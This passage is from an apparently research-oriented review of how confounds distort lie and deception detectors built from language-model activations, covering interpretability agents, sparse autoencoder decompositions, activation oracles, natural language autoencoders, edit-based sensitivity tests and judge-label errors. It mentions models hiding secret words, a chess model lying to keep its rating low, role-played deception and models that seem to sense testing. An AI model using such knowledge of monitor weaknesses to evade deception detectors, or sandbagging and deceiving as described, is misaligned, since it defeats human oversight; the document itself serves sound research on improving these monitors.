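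One feature's first description was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but after revision the agent concluded that the feature responded to informal French. For another feature, an explanation about code and equations remained about as well supported as one about medical research, so the agent reported both. Reporting both is useful in a confound search because a direction can have several unrelated triggers.

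A revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the original explanation competed with up to four revisions, and if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Gemini's and Claude's revisions therefore did about as well as chance, and GPT-4o mini's did worse. Revision clearly helped in some cases, but these averages don't show that it usually does.

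*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli et al., 2026) tests an agent called HYVE on 84 small models that implement short programs, so their inner workings are known. HYVE takes one component at a time, records how it behaves, and proposes an explanation of what it does. It then tests the explanation by intervening on the component, for example by replacing its output. If the test refutes the explanation, HYVE tries again with that failure in its prompt, up to three times.

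With the best language model for each task, HYVE assigned 79% of components to the correct role out of five and correctly described what 83% of the models compute. Removing the test stage lowered the share of models described correctly for every language model, by 1 to 14 points.

Testing explanations was harder for the agents than proposing them. In a sample of 17 components, nearly all the proposals from the three strongest language models followed from their observations. Their test plans scored between 1.24 and 1.71 out of 2 on whether they could settle the question. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but only 52% of its code ran without an error.

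In one case, an agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words. Its plan could show that the component mattered for detecting spam, but not that it combined information. An agent studying a lie detector could make the same mistake. If it proposed that lists of forbidden conduct score high because they mention wrongdoing, scoring more such lists would not test that explanation. The agent would also need to score lists of permitted conduct in the same format.

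Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the models to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed steps. It described what the models compute as accurately as HYVE did, but ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the answer from example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

### Can an agent's track record be trusted?

The Claude Code result shows that an agent can give a correct explanation without having tested it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) raise this as one objection to judging agents by whether they reproduce published findings. They compared an agent's explanations with those of human experts on six tasks. The agent seemed competitive with the experts but did no better than a language model prompted once with a fixed set of experimental results.

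The experts' explanations were not always right either. Earlier researchers had concluded that one component attends to the previous token, but across 150 texts it gave that token the most attention only 42% of the time. On at least one task, the language model could reproduce the published answer without running any experiments, listing the components and what each one does.

Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the agent's experimental results to test how much the agent relied on memory. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so the agent did use the evidence. Accuracy barely fell at lower levels, which could mean that the agent relied partly on memory or that it could still interpret the results despite the noise. They also proposed a measure that needs no expert answers. If an explanation is right that two components do the same job, swapping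 their weights should barely change the model's behaviour.

An agent that has read about lie detectors firing on fiction can immediately suggest fiction as a confound. This helps the search, but it is weak evidence that the agent can find a confound nobody has described. One check is to give the agent the same texts with their scores shuffled. If it still suggests fiction, the suggestion probably comes from what it has read rather than from the scores.

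Human approval is not a reliable test either. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how a language model's play in Diplomacy changed during training. One method summarised the games, then summarised those summaries, and had Claude Opus 4.5 propose 14 hypotheses from the result. Other hypotheses came from individual sparse autoencoder features or groups of them.

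Three experts rated how helpful each hypothesis was. Judge models then tried to identify which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without the hypothesis.

| Source of the hypotheses | Experts' rating for helpfulness (0 to 1) | Hypotheses that significantly helped the judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 (90%) |
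| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but these did worst in the test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because a 250-token excerpt is too short to show a player "proposing pacts while secretly planning aggression". The exact percentages are also uncertain, since none of the nine hypotheses from summaries and single features named in the paper's results reaches *p* < 0.05. However, a second study with 32 people had a similar result. Only one of the hypotheses from summaries that they tried, about a growing focus on attacking Germany, helped them tell early play from late play.

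## Can a rival explanation be read from the direction itself?

A language model that compares samples of text can only suggest confounds that appear in them. The direction is the same whichever texts a researcher has, so it may be a better place to look for hypotheses. There are two ways to turn its several thousand numbers into words. A researcher can split the direction into features that already have descriptions, or give it to a verbaliser, a language model trained to describe activations.

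### Splitting a score into features

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation *h* as a sum of feature vectors, *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, plus a constant. The vector *d*ᵢ is fixed for each feature, and *f*ᵢ measures how active the feature is. A direction's score therefore splits up in the same way, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, point out:

*w* · *h* ≈ *f*₁(*w* · *d*₁) + *f*₂(*w* · *d*₂) + …

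*w* · *d*ᵢ is the feature's alignment with the direction. Computing it requires no text, but a feature's contribution to a score also depends on how active it is. The invented figures below are for a deception direction with a threshold of 3.5.

| Feature | Alignment | Activity on a lie | Contribution | Activity on a disclaimer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
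| Concealing a fact | 0.5 | 8 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal wording | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Total score | | | 4.2 | | 4.0 |

The detector flags both texts. Legal wording causes the false alarm, although it has the lowest alignment with the direction. Espionage has the highest alignment but contributes nothing here, though it would matter if someone ran the detector on spy novels.

The difference is large on real probes too. Tiwari and colleagues decomposed a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using an autoencoder with 16,384 features. They chose 16 features by alignment alone and 16 by both alignment and activity, and the two sets shared only three features. Removing the first set changed the probe's score by 16%, while removing the second changed it by 40%.

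A logistic regression probe was left out because its main features depended on an arbitrary setting, the penalty on large weights. Its training accuracy was at least 98% at every setting, but its top 30 features under the strongest penalty had almost nothing in common with those of the unpenalised probe. One can still list the features of a single fitted probe, but a probe refitted with another penalty may have different confounds.

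A decomposition can also hide a confound inside a feature whose label doesn't mention it. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows in experiments on artificial data that when two features tend to occur together, the autoencoder mixes one into the vector for the other. If most of the lies in a corpus were about money, a "lying" feature might also partly represent money, and the decomposition would not list money separately. Still, decomposition seems to preserve much of the information about deception. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), probes fitted to the features of Gemma-2-27B detected deception about as well as probes fitted to its activations.

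### Why not encode the direction directly?

Running the direction through the autoencoder as if it were an activation, instead of using the alignments, can produce output that reflects almost entirely the autoencoder. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tried this with a direction for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The most active feature had a value of 95.04 for the direction and 89.06 for a vector of zeros, and four of the top five features were the same for both.

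This happens because a model's activations share a large component, whatever the text. The shared component is strongly negative for the top feature, so the autoencoder learned to add 86.20 to cancel it. Subtracting one class mean from another removes the shared component, but the autoencoder still adds the 86.20. Making the direction longer doesn't bring the shared component back.

Features also can't have negative values, so the autoencoder can't show that a feature is more active on the negative examples, as 51.2% of the features active on the corrigibility prompts were. It may instead activate an irrelevant feature that happens to point the opposite way.

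Mayne and colleagues suggest running the autoencoder on the positive and negative examples separately and then subtracting the feature values. This suits a difference of means, but the weights of a logistic regression are not a difference between two activations, so the alignments are the natural choice for them.

### A toxicity probe that depends on words

A decomposition shows which features are present at one layer, but not where they came from. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced the scores of four difference-of-means probes, for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, back through Gemma-2-2B. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder's features reconstruct what each feed-forward block adds to the activation. These features influence one another through known weights, so a program can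 follow a score back to the features that produced it.

For each concept, they traced 100 prompts and tried to predict each prompt's score from which features were present. On toxicity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores reached 0.86. Most of the predictive power came from two first-layer features, one active on insults about mental capacity and the other on expletives and slurs. The predicted score moved by over 17 points when either was active.

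The researchers trained the probe on toxic sentences paired with clean versions that have the same meaning, so that it would isolate the intent to harm. But cleaning up a sentence usually means removing the offensive words, so those words still separate the two classes. An obvious rival explanation is that the probe mostly detects them. If so, a complaint quoting a slur should score high and a politely worded threat should score low. Both predictions are easy to test.

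The other three concepts were less predictable. The rank correlation peaked at 0.66 for truthfulness. For sentiment and reasoning, the features explained at most 23% and 14% of the variation in scores. The features still mattered to the sentiment probe, whose average score fell from 28.31 to −12.11 when about 200 features specific to it were removed. The prediction used only whether each feature was present, not its strength, and was trained on just 100 prompts. Palit and colleagues add that the sentiment of a film review depends on metaphor and negation across a whole sentence. A confound that depended on sentence structure would be equally hard to find in a list of features.

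One of the most informative features for truthfulness is active on place names. Palit and colleagues interpret it as a detector of geographic errors, such as giving Berlin as the capital of France. But true statements about capitals also contain place names, so geography is a candidate confound, even though the researchers included other subjects to prevent this.

Their descriptions of features need checking as well. The feature for expletives and slurs was also present in 87 of the 100 film reviews and about equally active on positive and negative ones. In those reviews, they describe it as a marker of evaluative style. As with neuron 221 in BERT, the description depends on which texts someone looked at.

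### Activation Oracles

A verbaliser isn't limited to a fixed list of features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, a program changes the oracle's own activation *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖,

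where *v* is the vector under study and ‖*v*‖ is its length. This rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so a short vector has as much influence as a long one.

The oracles learned from about a million examples, made up of questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the activations. The researchers tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Oracles could also often identify what a model had been fine-tuned on, such as risky financial advice, from the difference between its activations and those of the original model. This is encouraging because many honesty directions are also differences between activations.

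A researcher could inject an honesty direction into an activation oracle and ask what kind of text the direction comes from. The question has to be open-ended if the confound is unlisted, and oracles are worse at open-ended questions. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) asked four oracles to name secret words. The oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time. Having them score each of 20 candidate words instead raised accuracy for all four, and more than doubled it in the best case.

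An oracle's stated confidence was useless for judging whether its answer was right, and one oracle stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Agreement among 20 sampled answers was a much better guide, so it makes sense to query an oracle about a direction many times and pursue only the answers that recur.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's answer also depends on the question, and a question that mentions dishonesty invites an answer about dishonesty. A natural language autoencoder, a method Anthropic introduced in 2026, avoids this by using the same neutral prompt every time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how it works. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short phrases about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads the phrases and tries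 to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt vector *ĥ* is close to the original *h*. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. On three Claude models the figure was about 0.6 to 0.8. A confound could easily be in the part that the description loses, because a direction can depend on something that accounts for very little of the variation in activations.

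The descriptions can contain information that is hard to get from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B guess bloggers' age groups, the periods in which books were written, and essay writers' native languages. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text. A designer could miss a confound like a writer's native language even after reading every training example.

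Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about it. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. A false claim about what the model is deciding would then have little or no effect on the reconstruction.

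Anthropic's tests support part of this objection. Removing a true claim about the text harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but among false claims, removing one on a related subject did more harm than removing an unrelated one. Claims that are close to the truth can therefore raise the reward even when they are false. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. Bazzani and Mossing made the claims more accurate by adding a short final phase in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. But the verbaliser then became worse at recognising concepts they had injected into the model as directions.

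In a confound search, the more literal part of a description is more useful. Anyone can test the hypothesis "responds to words like 'sorry'" by editing a text, whereas "softening bad news" sounds like a target concept and could make a poor direction look good. Šekrst and Geld discuss a real case in which descriptions suggested that a model believed it was being tested. The signs of this belief weakened when researchers made the prompts more realistic, but the same would happen if the activations tracked artificial wording or benchmark format. A verbaliser could likewise describe an honesty direction as "deception" when the direction tracks role-play prompts.

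### Describing a difference

These verbalisers were trained on complete activations, which all share a component that a difference between activations lacks. A difference is therefore unlike anything in their training data. The same is true for sparse autoencoders. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on four models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*.

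They began with analogies such as "king" − "man" + "woman", which should give "queen". When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word. This is weaker evidence about directions than it seems, because adding two activations and subtracting one leaves one copy of the shared component, while a difference of means leaves none.

They then used true differences, subtracting the original model's activation from that of a model fine-tuned to keep a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of these models, at least at some token positions. But "book" appeared in the descriptions for every model, whatever its secret word. Random directions would be a useful control here too, since a word that also appears in their descriptions probably comes from the verbaliser.

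The method did less well at identifying what three models had learned from harmful advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for an Activation Oracle and 3.55 for an older method that needs no training. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The method's descriptions usually opened with a genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and the judge mistook these recurring labels for the finding.

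Further training on activation differences raised the share of descriptions containing the secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% on one model, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% on another. Classifier weights are probably even harder to describe, because they are not differences between activations.

One way around the problem is to add the direction to an ordinary activation, which keeps the shared component, and see how the description changes. Bazzani and Mossing similarly injected directions for 58 concepts into the middle of a model. The verbaliser identified the concepts more reliably from activations at or soon after the injection layer than from those at the later layer it was trained on.

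### CHIVE and the transcript-only baseline

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether these tools add anything. Its system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

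CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

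None of the three tools improved the predictor's performance over reading the transcript alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Claude, and after an overnight attempt to optimise how the predictor used each tool. The tools sometimes helped, but at other times missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript. Among claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the causal link appeared explicitly in the natural language autoencoder's output for only 0.6%. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive evidence.

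CHIVE's task is most like judging a confound that someone has already listed. Researchers would hardly need the tools for that even if the tools worked, because anyone who can compute a direction's score can edit the text and measure how the score changes. CHIVE doesn't test whether the tools can suggest a confound that nobody has thought of.

There is also some reason to doubt that a rival explanation can be read from the direction itself. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had led researchers to an explanation. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Claude Opus could guess all four explanations from a description of the behaviour alone.

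The transcripts given to CHIVE's predictors contained the cause of the behaviour, but a direction has no transcript. The closest equivalent is its training examples, and an ordinary reader may not be able to spot a confound in them such as the writers' native language. A fairer test would plant a confound of this kind in the training examples and fit a direction to them. One group of language models would then propose confounds from the examples alone, while another would also be given the tools' output. The tools would be worth using if the second group found the planted confound more often.

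## How can a discovered pattern be confirmed as a confound?

All of these searches end with some high-scoring texts and a guess about what they have in common. In the invented corpus search, the guess was that legal and medical disclaimers set off a lie detector. So far this is only a lead. The search picked the highest scores out of a great many, so part of the pattern may be luck. The false positives alone also can't show which property of a disclaimer raises the score. A researcher can check the lead in four steps:

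1. Score a fresh sample of disclaimers that played no part in the search, along with similar texts that are not disclaimers.
2. Make a nuisance edit, which changes the suspected confound and leaves the target concept as it was. For example, rewrite an honest refund notice in legal wording.
3. Make a placebo edit, which changes the text about as much but leaves both the confound and the target alone. An equally long note about delivery times would do.
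4. Compare the effect of the nuisance edit with the effect of changing the target concept.

### Retesting on fresh texts

Many patterns fail the first check. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied methods in which one model proposes patterns in another model's output. Depending on the method, about 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false. They then had each method spend half of its queries on searching and half on retesting its proposals, and corrected for the number of proposals. This cut the share of false patterns to roughly their 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer real patterns, on average, for the same number of queries.

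The correction uses e-values. An e-value measures the evidence for a pattern and averages at most 1 if the pattern isn't real. Researchers can multiply the e-values from successive batches, so they can keep testing a doubtful pattern without fixing the sample size in advance. One standard conversion turns a *p*-value of 0.001 into an e-value of about 16, and two such batches give about 250. With 20 patterns under test and a target of 10% false discoveries, a pattern that has to pass on its own needs an e-value of 20/0.1 = 200.

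### Why edits need placebos

A fresh sample can confirm that disclaimers score high but can't show why. A nuisance edit gives better evidence of the cause because it compares two versions of the same text. However, the editor is usually a language model, which rarely changes only what it is asked to change. *UNMASK* lists this as a limitation of its own edits.

In *RATE*, for example, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to begin with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse. A reward model gave −7.6 to a review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and −5.6 to its rewrite, which began "Great to see some of my favorite stars". GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being asked, so the higher score may reflect the corrected spelling rather than the new first letter.

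One solution is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restored the opening "It was great", and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because neither has typos. This works if the editor makes the same stray changes in both directions and those changes affect the score independently of the attribute under study. It would fail for disclaimers if adding legal wording made the rest of the text stiffer and removing it made the rest more casual.

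Researchers can use a placebo edit to estimate how far the score moves when nothing relevant has changed, then check whether the nuisance edit moves it further.

### Calculating sensitivity to a nuisance

Klein, whose two-score example showed that equal AUROCs can hide a confound, turns the last three checks into a single scale:

sensitivity = (mean change in score when only the nuisance changes) / (mean score with the target − mean score without it).

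The change counts as positive if the score rises when the nuisance takes the value that accompanied the target in training. The denominator comes from texts in which the target and the nuisance are uncorrelated. A sensitivity of 0 means that changing the nuisance has no net effect on the score, and 1 means that it shifts the score as much as changing the target class does.

This example uses invented figures for a lie detector and four honest passages. Lies score 3.5 on average and honest texts score 1.0, a gap of 2.5.

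| Passage | Original score | With legal wording | Change | Change after placebo edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund notice | 0.8 | 2.3 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| Medicine leaflet | 1.2 | 2.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Recipe | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Travel advice | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

The mean change is 1.0, so the sensitivity is 1.0/2.5 = 0.4. The placebo changes average zero, and their absolute values average 0.15, or 0.06 on the same scale. The legal wording therefore clearly matters. Whether it matters in practice also depends on the threshold. The legal wording would cause two false alarms at a threshold of 2.1 and none at 2.5.

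### Equally accurate probes, unequal sensitivity

Klein applied this measure to two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. In his main experiment, 90% of the positive training examples carried the nuisance and 90% of the negative ones lacked it. He fitted ten standard probes at each of seven layers, using the difference of class means, logistic regression, and partial least squares, which finds directions that vary with the label. He then selected the probes whose AUROC was demonstrably within 0.01 of the best. The table gives the range of sensitivities among these probes.

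| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Nine Qwen probes for restaurant service were equally accurate. Rewriting only a review's comments about food moved the most sensitive probe's service score 83% of the way from one class to the other. Placebo edits, which swapped neutral words for synonyms, had median effects of 0.01 to 0.06. AUROC did not reliably predict which probes were sensitive. Among reasonably accurate probes, its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

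A probe can respond strongly to its target and still be sensitive to a confound. Across both models and every training mix, the most accurate restaurant probes all responded to edits of the service opinion about as they should, with values from 0.84 to 1.19, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

The two Amazon settings show that a designer can't dismiss a confound just because it seems unrelated to the target. A correlation with the target in the training set can be enough to raise sensitivity to it. In ordinary reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. Yet when Klein gave both features the same correlation with the target in training, the median sensitivity was higher for the first person (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06). Part of that gap was there before the correlation,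 since sensitivity rose from its level under balanced training by 0.11 to 0.16 for the first person and by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation.

### Balancing and erasing the nuisance

Klein balanced the training examples so that the nuisance was equally common with and without the target. Sensitivity then fell to within 0.08 of zero for the best probes on biographies and Amazon reviews, but on restaurant reviews it stayed between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen. The food and service directions overlap there, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so balancing can't fully separate them.

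The average also understates the remaining effect. For Qwen's restaurant probes, the median sensitivity after balancing was 0.07, but it was 0.25 when Klein ignored the signs of the changes. Food edits still raised the scores of some reviews and lowered those of others. The placebo figure was 0.06, but the placebo edits were smaller than the food edits, so the two aren't quite comparable.

Klein also tried erasing the nuisance. He worked out how activations differ with and without the nuisance among texts of the same target class, removed those differences from every activation, and fitted a logistic regression. On Qwen, this lowered the sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.34 for restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.07 for biographies, with little or no loss of accuracy. This is only a partial success, because an opinion about food still shifts the restaurant score by about a third of the gap between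 good and bad service.

An easier remedy, which needs no edits, is to fit many probes and choose the one that does best on texts where the target and the nuisance differ, such as reviews that praise the food and complain about the service. This lowered the restaurant figure for Qwen from 0.69 to 0.54, or to 0.34 when the erased probes were among the candidates.

All three remedies need labels for the nuisance, so a person or a search must identify it first. Klein's results are also limited to one named nuisance per setting.

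His edits weren't perfect, so two judge models had to agree that each one had left the target unchanged. For the Amazon reviews, a word list also checked for the nuisance itself. In the restaurant reviews, which have human labels, filtering raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94% but discarded half of the correct ones. Two other language models flagged 12% and 22% of the accepted negation edits as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or as breaking the text. For example, replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also sharpens the criticism. Tests of whether a lie detector responds to negation will have the same problem, because a denial and its paraphrase seldom mean exactly the same thing.

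### Probes fitted only to false positives

If confounds account for much of a probe's accuracy, a probe fitted to the confounds alone should be nearly as accurate. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this on image-classifier probes. For each object, they trained one probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They trained a second probe with 50 of the first probe's false positives as its positive examples, so none of its training images contained the object. The second probes' directions, which were deliberately misaligned concept vectors, were nearly as accurate as the originals.

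The two directions for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for sinks and toilets, which are different objects found in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a large part of a standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. That may well be true, but some of the similarity between the two probes comes from the design. The false positives are negatives that score unusually high on the first probe's direction, so the contrast between them and ordinary negatives will partly align with that direction, whatever it tracks. Even if the first probe tracked only the object, with some noise, the second would reproduce part of its accuracy.

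Their background test avoids this problem and is much closer to a nuisance edit. They kept the object and replaced the rest of the image with a random scene. The accuracy of standard probes fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%. The edited images therefore still contained information about the object that the standard probes mostly failed to use. However, the test had no placebo, such as moving a car from one road to another, which would show how much of the drop comes from cutting and pasting.

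The same experiment would be easy to run on a lie detector. One would fit a new direction to separate honest replies that the detector flags from honest replies that it doesn't, then test how well the new direction detects real lies. This would need a second control, which applies the same procedure to a direction known to be clean. The experiment also assumes that the flagged replies are honest.

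### When the judge is wrong

To find a false positive, an annotator or judge has to recognise that the target concept is absent. Annotators can usually see whether an image contains a car, but whether a model is lying depends partly on what it believes, which a judge can't see from the text. A lie detector is most useful when it catches lies that a reader would miss, so when it flags a reply that the judge labels honest, either could be right.

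Suppose a detector flags 1,000 replies and every one is a lie, but the judge recognises only 60% of them. The other 400 will look like false positives, and a language model asked what they have in common will probably report a pattern. That pattern may be real, but it would describe the lies the judge misses rather than a confound in the detector.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from medical testing. Let *p* be the share of replies that the judge calls lies, *q*₁ the chance that it recognises a lie, and *q*₀ the chance that it recognises an honest reply. The estimated share of lies is

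(*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In the example, *p* and *q*₁ are both 0.6. If *q*₀ is 0.95, the formula gives 0.55/0.55 = 1, the correct answer. If the judge instead called 30% of the replies lies and had *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.8, the estimate would be 0.1/0.7, or 14%. In that case, the judge would be labeling some honest replies as lies, which would hide false positives.

The correction needs a sample with reliable human labels, and it can fix only the total, not identify which replies the judge got wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the corrected figure can be badly biased when the judge's error rates differ between the labelled sample and the data under study, especially if the judge is weak. A confound search is likely to create this difference because it selects unusual texts, and a judge with the same weaknesses as the detector will make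 more mistakes on them than on ordinary ones. The human labels should therefore come from the flagged texts.

For lies, though, reliable labels are hard to get. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 changed about 25% of the labels in the Anthropic dataset when it reviewed them with access to the correct answers and other background information. The original labels came from simple signals, such as whether a model changed its answer after the user expressed an opinion, but models sometimes change their answers at random. In one category, where models may judge a message differently if it is framed as their own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

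The reviewed labels are probably better, but how much better is unknown. Hopkins and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one human annotator on at most ten examples per category, and agreement ranged from 60% for games to 100% for sycophancy. GPT-5's instructions also differ from the study's definition of a lie, which requires the model being judged to know that its statement is false. GPT-5 was told to compare the content with the evidence and not to infer intent, although it was also told to exclude honest mistakes.

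### When people disagree about the concept

Better judges wouldn't remove every disagreement, because researchers differ on whether falsehoods told in a role count as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a test in which a model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also narrated the scene, beginning "I snap to attention". Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone, since an author who writes a liar's lines isn't lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count falsehoods told in a role as lies, while Gupta and colleagues treated every flag on a recital as a false positive. Whether a detector is wrong to flag role-play therefore depends on the standard used.

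The table separates this kind of dispute from the two kinds of error, with invented verdicts on three flagged texts.

| Flagged text | Judge | People who have read everything | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard medical disclaimer | Honest | Honest | The probe is wrong |
| A chess model, told to keep its rating low, calls a weaker move its best | Honest | A lie | The judge is wrong |
| A character in a spy story lies to the president | Honest | They agree on what happened but not on whether it is a lie | The concept is disputed |

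More evidence can expose a mistake by the judge, but it can't settle the third case, where the researcher has to choose a definition or report results under both. If 100 flags consist of 50 undisputed lies, 30 lies told in a role and 20 disclaimers, the share of false positives is 20% if lies told in a role count as lies and 50% if they don't. Edits are still useful here, because placing the same false sentence inside and outside a story shows how much the fictional setting changes the score. People can agree on that number even if they disagree about whether the setting is a confound.

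Sometimes it is also unclear what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get it to admit that it wasn't. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They think the first prompt changed what the model believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" a mistake rather than a lie. In role-play scenarios like the one with the secret service agent, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Following up like this is an easy way to sort doubtful cases, but it fails if the model keeps up the lie in its answer.

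### What the score tracks and what the model uses

Even if legal wording raises the score on fresh texts, edits confirm the effect, placebos do nothing, and careful readers agree that nobody is lying, these checks show only that the wording affects the score. An activation contains a lot of information that later layers may ignore, and a probe can read any of it. Klein's edits change the text and measure the score, so they don't show what the model does with that information.

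Tiwari and colleagues measured the difference with the truth probe that they had split into sparse autoencoder features. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true. They ranked the features both by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed features from the activation and let the model finish its answer.

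Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, compared with 1% for random features. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, while removing the shared ones shifted it by 5%.

The contrast was weaker when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%, so the model seems to make some use of the features that matter mainly to the probe. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 flipped answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct.

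Whether the model uses the legal wording doesn't matter to someone who only wants to monitor it, because a false alarm is equally unwelcome either way. It matters to someone who wants to change the model's behaviour by adding or removing the direction, or who claims that the direction shows how the model decides to lie. They would have to remove the part of the activation that represents legal wording and check whether the model's replies change, as well as its score.

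## How much of the space of untested alternatives do these searches cover?

Suppose a researcher has confirmed three confounds in a lie detector: legal wording, fraud warnings and lists of forbidden conduct. How many alternatives remain depends on whether the researcher counts untested rival explanations or the inputs on which an unknown confound sets off the detector.

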